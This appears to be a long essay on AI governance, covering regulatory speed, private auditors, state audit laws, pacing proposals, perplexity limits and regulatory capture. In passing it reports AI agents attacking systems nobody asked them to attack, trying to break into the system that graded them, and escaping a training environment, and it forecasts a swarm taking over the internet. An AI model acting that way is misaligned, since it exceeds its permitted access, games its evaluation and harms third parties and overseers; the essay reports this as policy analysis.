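China has quickly turned broad duties for AI providers into measurable standards, as *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) recounts. A regulation that took effect in August 2023 required providers of generative AI to prevent discrimination and adhere to "core socialist values", among other things. By the next year, a technical committee had specified how to test for compliance. Providers must keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and at most 5 per cent of the second. The example also shows that an agency can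 write censorship tests as quickly as safety tests. Nobody yet knows how China's standards affect the quality and cost of the models.

American agencies have to go more slowly. Before changing a binding rule, they must publish a draft, invite comments and give reasons for their decision. Khan (2026) makes this point in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology review of an OpenAI proposal with the same title. Her example is a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, officials still had not settled which incidents operators must report. Delegating the decision had moved the delay from Congress to the agency. Khan still sees value in the procedure, because open consultation makes it harder for the regulated companies to steer each revision and predictable rules let them plan.

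An agency also needs staff who understand frontier models, and few people do. Special hiring powers can speed up recruitment, but AI companies still pay more. Many of the best candidates will come from those companies and may return to them, so the agency needs rules on conflicts of interest.

Khan replies that the job may be smaller than it looks, because there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could assess their models directly, without waiting for an industry of private assessors to develop. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* proposes spreading the work through a network of institutes that share test methods, so that countries don't each have to invent their own.

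### One dangerous model under two designs

Suppose a company trains a model that is far better than earlier ones at finding serious flaws in widely used software. Maintainers could use it to repair the flaws, and criminals could use it to break in. The invented numbers below illustrate what takes time under an if-then law that already covers this ability, and under a goal-setting law whose agency has not yet written a rule about it.

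| Step | If-then law | Goal-setting law |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the ability | 14 days of company tests before release | 30 days of reports from users after release |
| Settle the response | 14 days for an outside auditor to repeat the tests | 90 days to draft a rule |
| Consult | Done before the model existed | 60 days for comments and 90 to answer them |
| Apply the response | At once | 90 days for companies to comply |
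| **Total** | **28 days** | **360 days** |

Under the if-then law, the public cannot use the model during the 28 days, because its release depends on the result. After that, only vetted software maintainers can use it until a red team, testers who act as attackers, fails to get dangerous help from the public version. Under the goal-setting law, anyone can use the model for the whole 360 days. The process would still take 210 days if the agency could skip the comments and its answers to them, as American law allows when there is good cause. An ability that doubles every four months would grow by about 17 per cent in 28 days and nearly eightfold in 360.

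The comparison makes the if-then law look better than it is, because it assumes that somebody thought of software flaws beforehand and wrote a test that works. If the test misses the ability, the company releases the model and officials have to start on the slow path. If the test has a chance *c* of catching the ability, the expected delay is 28*c* + 360(1 − *c*) days, or about 61 days when *c* is 90 per cent and 194 days when *c* is 50 per cent. Each extra ten percentage points of reliability saves about 33 days, whereas halving the auditor's time saves at most a week. On these numbers, money spent on better tests shortens the delay more than money spent on faster auditors. The average may also understate the problem, since the abilities that nobody thought to test for could well be the most dangerous.

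### Private regulators under licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, want governments to keep control of regulatory goals without having to invent the technical methods. They argue that legislatures and agencies rely on standards that industry writes because they struggle to turn their own aims into technical requirements. But many of those standards settle questions of value. An international technical report, for example, sets out statistical measures of bias in AI, although judges, juries and regulators usually decide what counts as bias through case law, and the engineers who write such reports do not answer to the public.

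In a regulatory market, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low number of accidents. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve the outcome, and every company in the regulated business must buy one regulator's services. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors its customers and penalises violations. A bank regulator might build machine-learning tools that regularly sample each bank's transactions and check how its AI systems behave. Competition gives regulators a reason to look for better and cheaper methods, which they can adopt without waiting for a new statute. A regulator could also hold licences in several countries and adapt its service to each government's goals.

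Companies that can choose their regulator will be tempted to choose a lenient one. An earlier version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), answers that private regulators must show that they achieve the outcomes the government sets to keep their licences. A regulator that wins customers by being lenient would then risk losing its whole business.

That answer works well for fraud, which happens every day and leaves records, but much less well for rare disasters. Suppose a strict regulator's customers run a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and a lenient regulator's customers run a 2 per cent chance. The strict regulator has about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record after ten years (0.99^10), and the lenient one about 82 per cent (0.98^10). A government could hardly tell them apart from their records alone. It would have to judge their methods, which would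 take much of the expertise that the market was meant to supply. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every problem, and catastrophic risk from frontier AI may be one of the harder cases.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary version. A government commission would license private standard-setting bodies, and developers who chose to join one would get some protection from legal liability (a safe harbour). The body could revoke that protection if a developer broke its rules. The protection gives companies a reason to join, but a body that depends on its members may be slow to punish them.

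### What three states have enacted

California considered something close to a licensing system in SB 813, then passed a much weaker version. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) names the organisation Fathom as the bill's source. Earlier versions would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for compliance with the law and advanced standards for systems that go well beyond it, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Amendments on 24 August 2026 removed the commission and the state standards. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, welcomed the amendments in a letter but still opposed the bill.

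Newsom signed what was left of the bill on 9 September. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must review the criteria regularly and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers don't have to hire a verifier. Verifiers may accept payment from the companies they assess, but not on terms that depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, almost 28 months after Newsom signed it. After that date, unregistered auditors may not check compliance with state law.

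Illinois has gone further than California and since July 2026 has had a law that requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) presents the objection that the law depends on a profession that does not exist. No one has yet settled who is qualified to do these audits. California is working on that question but does not require audits. Virginia has so far only ordered a study, which could lead to a licensing bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

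The Business Software Alliance complains that SB 813 sets no minimum experience for verifiers and requires no independent validation of their methods. It also notes that a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence when someone sues over harm from AI, and fears that companies will buy audits to protect themselves. That pressure may be the main reason a voluntary law has any effect. OpenAI, though a member of the alliance, supported both California laws.

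Funding verifiers independently is also difficult. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR investigated an attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI computation, which OpenAI supplied free. California's rule against payment that depends on results would stop a company from paying for a favorable verdict, but verifiers could still depend on the companies for money.

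### AI in the regulator's office

METR did that work with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Regulators will probably do more of this, because AI may be the only thing fast enough to search the records that thousands of AI agents leave. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to build their own AI tools, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* suggests using AI to write tests and watch for violations.

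Governments have started by using AI for tasks much easier than judging whether a frontier model is safe. California has an assistant called AskCA that helps residents find state services, and state employees have been testing another called Poppy. These assistants may save time. Xavier, drawing on research about digital government, adds that agencies gain little from AI unless they also change their routines and settle who is accountable for the results.

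In the imagined case of the software flaws, drafting the rule and answering the comments take 180 of the 360 days. If AI helped the agency cut that time by two-thirds, the total would fall to 240 days. AI could do little to shorten the 60-day comment period, which gives people outside the agency time to read the draft and object.

Institutions that use AI to decide faster may still decide badly. Officials might restrict the flaw-finding model within a day, which would keep it from the maintainers who most need it while criminals find the same flaws with a rival's model. METR's staff found that none of the AI-designed tests were useful, which is a reason for caution about any plan that relies on AI to write tests. An investigator who uses a model from the same family as the one under investigation may also share its blind spots. Defenders can reply that AI could give officials more time to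 think by taking over slow clerical work. That is possible, but a government in a hurry might shorten deadlines instead.

### OpenAI's blueprint as a test

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) combines several of these designs. Congress would write a national law based on recent state laws and override state rules on the same risks. It would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models. Once CAISI had enough staff and skill, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. Private assessors certified by CAISI, some of them using AI, would regularly check activity inside the companies, especially progress towards AI that improves itself.

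CAISI could recommend safeguards, but the company would decide whether to release the model. The company would publish CAISI's findings along with its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the company could release the model without penalty.

Under these rules, CAISI might advise the maker of the flaw-finding model to give it to software maintainers first. The company could still release it to everyone the same day, as long as it published the advice and its response. If CAISI were too busy with other models to meet its deadline, the company would not have to wait for the advice.

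Khan concludes that the "mandatory" evaluation is closer to advisory and binds least when the agency is most overloaded. Publicity and the threat of lawsuits may be enough for ordinary harms, but neither can undo a catastrophe. She suggests giving CAISI more time when it misses a deadline, instead of granting permission automatically.

She also worries that Congress would override state laws too early. It could do so in a single vote, while CAISI would need years to develop its tests and certify assessors. One of those state laws, California's SB 53, already requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and it could lapse before any replacement was working.

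The blueprint does not define a term as basic as "severe risk", and nobody has an agreed way to measure progress towards self-improving AI. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the measures with the companies. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but whoever designs the measures largely decides what counts as dangerous. She proposes that CAISI publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say over their content.

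OpenAI can fairly answer that it asks for the agency to get staff and money before new duties, and that a deadline protects companies from an agency that never finishes. Khan also grants that not having a single government censor between a company and its users has real value.

Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Under these plans, two equally fast agencies could get opposite results, because whether a model is released during its evaluation depends on who can block it. An agency with a veto could keep a dangerous model off the market until it had finished its evaluation, but it could also hold back a harmless model or one that the government of the day disliked.

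## Proposals to slow AI until institutions catch up

A government that cannot make its agencies faster could try to slow down the technology they oversee. Marchant set this option aside as unrealistic in 2011. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for a slowdown.

In June 2026, Dario Amodei still blamed slow politics for the gap between AI and institutions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. By September, he wanted AI itself to slow down.

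### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded them. The attack did little damage, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. METR's November assessment supports the first reason, but the internet takeover is a forecast and much harder to check.

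Pacing the frontier means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable models improve, so that safety work and oversight can keep up. Companies would go on training models, but they would take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Amodei proposes three steps, not necessarily in this order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company lets outside assessors work inside it, with access like an employee's, to check that it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
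2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in their way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei still thinks the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in a 2023 open letter made little sense. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world, deceive people to any significant extent or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn from how current models go wrong, and he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

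This explains why alignment researchers had little use for a pause in 2023, but legislators could have used one. If a major law takes three years, a law begun in 2023 might have been in force by the time Amodei wrote. He says that society needs time for public deliberation, and it needed that time in 2023 too. He could answer that nobody knew then what a law should require, which is Collingridge's dilemma again.

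*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay by Landemore (2026) with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already called on Washington to back an international slowdown. They wanted to start with something close to Amodei's last step. Within hours of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need for pacing and made the same promise about evaluators. Elon Musk also agreed, replying that "Dario is right."

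### A waiting period for new models

Eleven weeks later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) named five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

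Under the speed limit, a company that trains a model that advances the frontier would have to wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, whereas Anthropic has begun with 14. Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

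Suppose such a limit applies to a company that takes 120 days to get from one model to the next, and whose newest model does most of the research. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 134 days and slow progress by about 10 per cent, while a 90-day wait would lengthen it to 210 days and slow progress by about 43 per cent. These figures are upper bounds, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

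The rule has more effect as research speeds up. If AI cut the cycle to 30 days, a 90-day wait would lengthen it to 120 days, reducing the pace by three-quarters. Under that rule, no company could use more than about four generations of models a year to develop their successors, however good its AI became at research. Anthropic's version, a 14-day wait, would allow 26, so it would do little to prevent a runaway process.

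Anthropic also postponed training its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei called the delay "very substantial", and it may be for a company in a close race. But if a major law takes legislators 36 months, six weeks is about 4 per cent of that time.

### OpenAI's limit and how to measure it

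On the day Part 2 appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each one. Altman and Brockman want companies to share the limits so that careful ones do not fall behind. They say OpenAI bore "a real competitive cost" when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment.

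They suggest defining the limit in terms of perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from pretraining, in which it learns to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of text. To measure how well pretraining went, researchers show the model text it has not seen and record the probability *p* it gave to each actual next word (or part of a word). The average of −ln *p* is the pretraining loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so better models have lower perplexity. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten words.

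Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but he sees serious drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns through rewards to write code, solve science problems and behave as an assistant. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan uses for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the benchmark index.

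| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which was more capable. Regulators also couldn't directly compare two companies' losses, because each company measures loss using its own texts and units.

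Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng, describes his argument that a company could, at almost no cost, change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. He also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has some evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents.

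*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives an extreme example of gaming, in which a very capable model never uses the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains one. Auditors would notice that trick at once. To catch subtler ones, they could read the training code and data, or train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. But some cases would be unclear even if the company wasn't trying to cheat, for instance if it trained its model to predict several words at a time instead of one.

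Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party enforces it. They expect people to notice the worst gaming and improve the standard over time. They also note that Pachocki himself acknowledged several weaknesses, including that the limit doesn't count progress outside pretraining.

Models whose weights anyone can download provide a rough estimate of the size of that failure. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares reasoning models built on base models of equal perplexity. Their capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply exactly to them, because companies under a limit would put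 more effort into everything the limit didn't cover.

Half speed would still help legislators a lot. If it stretched a four-month doubling time to eight months, an ability would grow about 23-fold during a 36-month law instead of 512-fold. The weakness Kaplan identifies is therefore a better reason to supplement a limit than to go without one. He proposes three additions: a score for the finished model's overall capability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. All three are harder to calculate than perplexity, and METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic shows how much people could disagree about the last.

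### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

Even if everyone accepted the same standard, each company might fear that the others would ignore it. Landemore and Tang describe two linked races, one between companies and one between the US and Chinese governments. American companies and officials resist binding rules mainly by arguing that China would win if America slowed down, so a deal between the two governments would also take away the companies' best excuse.

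People often describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think it is closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a parable of Rousseau's. A group of hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Every hunter would rather share the stag, and goes after a hare only if he stops trusting the others to stay.

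The difference shows in a small example where two companies each decide whether to pace or race. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff and the second is company B's.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A thinks B will pace with probability *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is the better choice only if *p* is greater than two-thirds. Two companies that trust each other will both pace, and neither will want to change. If they distrust each other, both will race, although both would be better off pacing.

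Trust is harder to establish in a larger group. With five frontier developers, each company has four rivals, and one defector may be enough to make a joint slowdown fail. If each rival is 90 per cent likely to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all four will is about 66 per cent (0.9^4).

If the payoff for racing alone is 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. This is more than 4*p*, the value of pacing, for every value of *p*. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance no longer suffices because a company does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will pace.

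Landemore and Tang believe that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the company that holds it. An executive who thinks catastrophe unlikely, or who expects the winner to take most of an enormous market, may well disagree. The dispute over which game the companies are playing is therefore largely about how dangerous AI is, which game theory cannot settle.

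If a lone racer does get 5, someone has to make racing alone less attractive. A government could penalize anyone who races alone by 2, which would restore the original game. Inspection could have the same effect without a penalty. Suppose evaluators have an even chance of catching a lone racer early enough for its rival to start racing too, so that both end up with 2. On average, racing alone is then worth 3.5 and pacing against a racer is worth 1. Pacing is again the better choice if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to pace. This assumes that a company that starts late can catch up completely, which may be optimistic when AI is speeding up its own development.

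Landemore and Tang want assurance instead of coercion, but they doubt that evaluators could reassure a rival government when the companies engage them and set the thresholds they apply. They would add an independent citizens' assembly as a witness that all sides could believe.

### Rivals in other countries

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would not. Amodei takes this objection seriously, and wants the United States to try to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The two governments have made a small start with a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

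Without an agreement, the United States can gain only as much time as its lead over China. Suppose that lead is eight months. If the United States stopped completely, China would catch up in eight months. If it continued at half speed, China would need sixteen months to catch up, but American developers would have made only eight months' progress in that time, so the delay would still be eight months. On these assumptions, Amodei's extra year or two would require a lead of a year or two. This calculation treats China's speed as fixed, but export controls might reduce it, and Chinese developers who learn from American models might slow down if they had less to copy.

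Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that even this would not be enough. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

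In the game above, an American pause would make China think the United States is more likely to pace, but it would also expose the United States to the worst payoff for as long as China kept racing. Whether the gamble is worth taking depends mostly on how long alignment will take. Amodei and Lifland disagree about that, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate it. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

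### Time gained but not used

Companies could use a slowdown to prepare for faster progress afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that companies under a pretraining limit might use the time to find better ways of training. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting store of unused progress an "overhang". Spies could steal it, or a company that broke the agreement could use it to catch up very quickly with the pre-slowdown trend. They note that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, which does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained. They would also limit research into better training methods, though evaluators would then have to examine a company's most valuable secrets.

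Governments may also waste the time a slowdown gives them. They would still have to hire inspectors and write rules, and legislators might feel less urgency if progress seemed to be under control. Amodei himself warns against letting pacing become an empty exercise.

On this point OpenAI's proposal has an advantage over a waiting period. A 90-day wait ends on schedule even if nobody has learned anything. Under OpenAI's plan, a company could not cross the next limit until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough, so it would have a reason to work on them during the delay. But somebody would have to judge the safeguards, and as Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

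### Leading companies and their lead

Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let frontier developers do vital safety work without giving up commercial advantage. Keeping that advantage may make pacing acceptable to them, but a cartel could defend its agreement the same way. If every company slowed down by the same proportion, the leader would stay in front and have more time to sell its existing products. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from making such agreements, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

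Whether a limit on AI protects the leading companies depends on the type of limit. A fixed ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets the others catch up, so it is a poor way to protect a lead. A waiting period hurts most the company whose newest model is the most useful for research. Requirements for audits and risk assessments look more like protection for large companies, which can afford them more easily than small ones.

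In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei is the wrong person to set the pace. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. In September 2026 Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, amid talk of a $30 trillion market. Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because the government would make rivals adopt practices Anthropic already had. He also expects the company to revise the proposals whenever they get in its way.

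His best example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks have those supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that evaluators earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for those jobs, while evaluators paid the same amount by people invested in Anthropic would hardly be independent. The arrangement reminds him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

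Part 2, which appeared after Karpf wrote, answers some of this by calling for legislation that Anthropic could not revise at will. The company has also delayed a model. Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, so investors do not seem to have been alarmed. The case for slowing down also does not depend on Amodei's motives. Lifland, who has no such company to protect, wants to go much further.

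Karpf's other complaint is that the industry should not shape its own regulation, however good its leaders' intentions. This still applies to Part 2, which is one company's outline for the law that would govern it. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could be much more aggressive in enforcing the rules and holding companies liable for harm. Tougher enforcement would not directly slow frontier AI development, but it would not need the companies' agreement.

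## Why central control may be the greater danger

Faster regulation and slower AI both require giving someone new power over the technology. Russell feared in *Icarus* that people would use such power for bad ends. Later critics have raised more specific concerns that a central authority may not know enough to act well, or may come to serve the industry it oversees. They also warn that control over AI may let a small group seize power, and that nobody may be able to remove a powerful authority if it turns bad.

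### What a centre cannot know

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of the knowledge problem in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that much of what keeps an economy running is knowledge of particular times and places, such as which machine stands idle or which ship is half empty, and that nobody has all of it. In his example, if a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users all over the world economise, most without knowing why. A planner would have to ask every user how much tin they could spare, and many of the answers would be out of date before the planner could act on them.

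The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments often simplify the world so that they can measure it. Foresters in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber a forest would yield, so they replaced mixed woodland with rows of Norway spruce. The first generation of trees grew very well, but later ones did badly because the foresters had unknowingly removed much of what kept the soil fertile. Scott saw the same habit in Soviet collective farms and in Tanzania's forced resettlement of villagers. He thought it led to the worst disasters only when an authoritarian state imposed its plans on a society too weak to resist.

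Kaplan's objection to a limit on pretraining loss is a modern case of Scott's problem. The authority would have a simple number to enforce, but companies could turn to riskier training that the limit does not cover.

All this counts heavily against detailed planning, but much less against a few prohibitions. A government can ban leaded petrol without knowing how each refinery and motorist will adapt, because it only has to know that lead is harmful. Hayek himself wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours were compatible with a competitive economy.

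Proposed rules for AI differ greatly in how much an authority must know. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons on its own requires very little knowledge. To enforce a tripwire for help with biological weapons, officials need a good test for one ability, and building one is a difficult but limited task. To set a speed limit for the whole frontier, they would have to weigh the danger against everything people lose by waiting, including medicines that nobody has yet invented. An authority that decided who could use how much computing power, and for what, would face Hayek's problem in full.

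Defenders of central oversight can add that some of the relevant knowledge is concentrated in the five or so frontier companies. A regulator could learn a great deal by placing capable people there, but would find it much harder to learn how millions of people use the models and what harm results. AI might help a central authority gather and interpret such information, but people never write down much of what they know, and AI will also make the economy more complicated. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

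### Whom the regulator ends up serving

Regulators who don't know enough about AI have to rely on outside experts. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that these experts work largely for dominant technology companies, which have a stake in what regulators are told. Fast innovation and concentrated resources increase the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

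George Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries, as a rule, acquire their regulation, and that it works "primarily for [their] benefit". The state can coerce people, which companies cannot lawfully do. An industry may want to use that power to get subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitutes (butter producers wanted to suppress margarine) or fixed prices.

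Subsidies are often less attractive to an industry than they seem, because new companies arrive to share them. The American oil industry obtained import quotas that raised the public's costs by at least $5 billion a year. Stigler estimated that a cash subsidy of only $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every newcomer. Controlling entry avoids this problem. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since 1938.

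Voters put up with such arrangements because each loses so little. The $5 billion came to about $25 a year for each of roughly 200 million Americans. Few people would study oil policy to save $25, but a refiner could afford to hire lobbyists.

Stigler's statistical evidence was weaker than his theory. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks. He found looser limits where farmers had more trucks, where the roads were better, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. He took the last pattern as a sign of the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, suggest instead that states with long rail hauls may have allowed heavier trucks because they had fewer people to put at risk. They also note that within a decade of Stigler's article the United States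 was deregulating airlines and trucking, and that industry often fought new environmental rules and lost.

Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's less absolute version of the theory, in which a rule can make people safer on balance and still favour large companies. For example, small drug developers struggle most with the cost of proving that a medicine works, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. This version seems easier to defend, and it fits requirements for AI audits quite well.

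Some early evidence about AI itself comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which reports 17 interviews with AI policy experts, one of them a group interview, held in January and February 2024. The experts were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. Most were American, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most. These were the most common answers.

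| Channel of influence | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer debate towards certain problems and remedies, for example by warning of a race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials at private meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers or supply the computing power they need | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold details about models and publicise flattering examples | 9 |
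| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence the press, which in turn influences policymakers | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Most worried that capture would mean weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to hold back competitors, and two doubted that it was happening. One argued that AI developers had not yet made a commercial success of their products, a reason that no longer holds. The other thought legal barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

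The counts show what experts chose to talk about, and are weak evidence of how much influence companies had. They do suggest that Stigler's account needs some adjustment for AI. A company whose rivals need a billion dollars to compete has less reason than a trucking firm to seek a licensing system, and more reason to seek lenient rules. Its interest in holding back openly available models, which anyone can run without paying the company, is closer to that of the butter producers.

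Some experts also worried that companies' own safety policies would set the agenda for later laws. This is a problem for supporters of if-then commitments, who want regulators to adopt methods that companies have already tried. A regulator that copies a company's policy gets tested rules, but the company chose what to test.

More recent work pays closer attention to government complicity. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines it alongside industry interference. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* mentions former policymakers who advise or work for AI companies, large political donations, and officials who own shares in regulated companies. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, such ties count as capture only if they lead to policy that harms the public, which is much harder to prove than the ties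 themselves.

People with no financial interest can help an industry capture its regulator without meaning to. Economists call this a coalition of "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups who gained from bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, applies the idea to AI. In its account, safety campaigners persuade lawmakers that the technology needs controls, and industry lobbyists then shape the controls to suit the industry.

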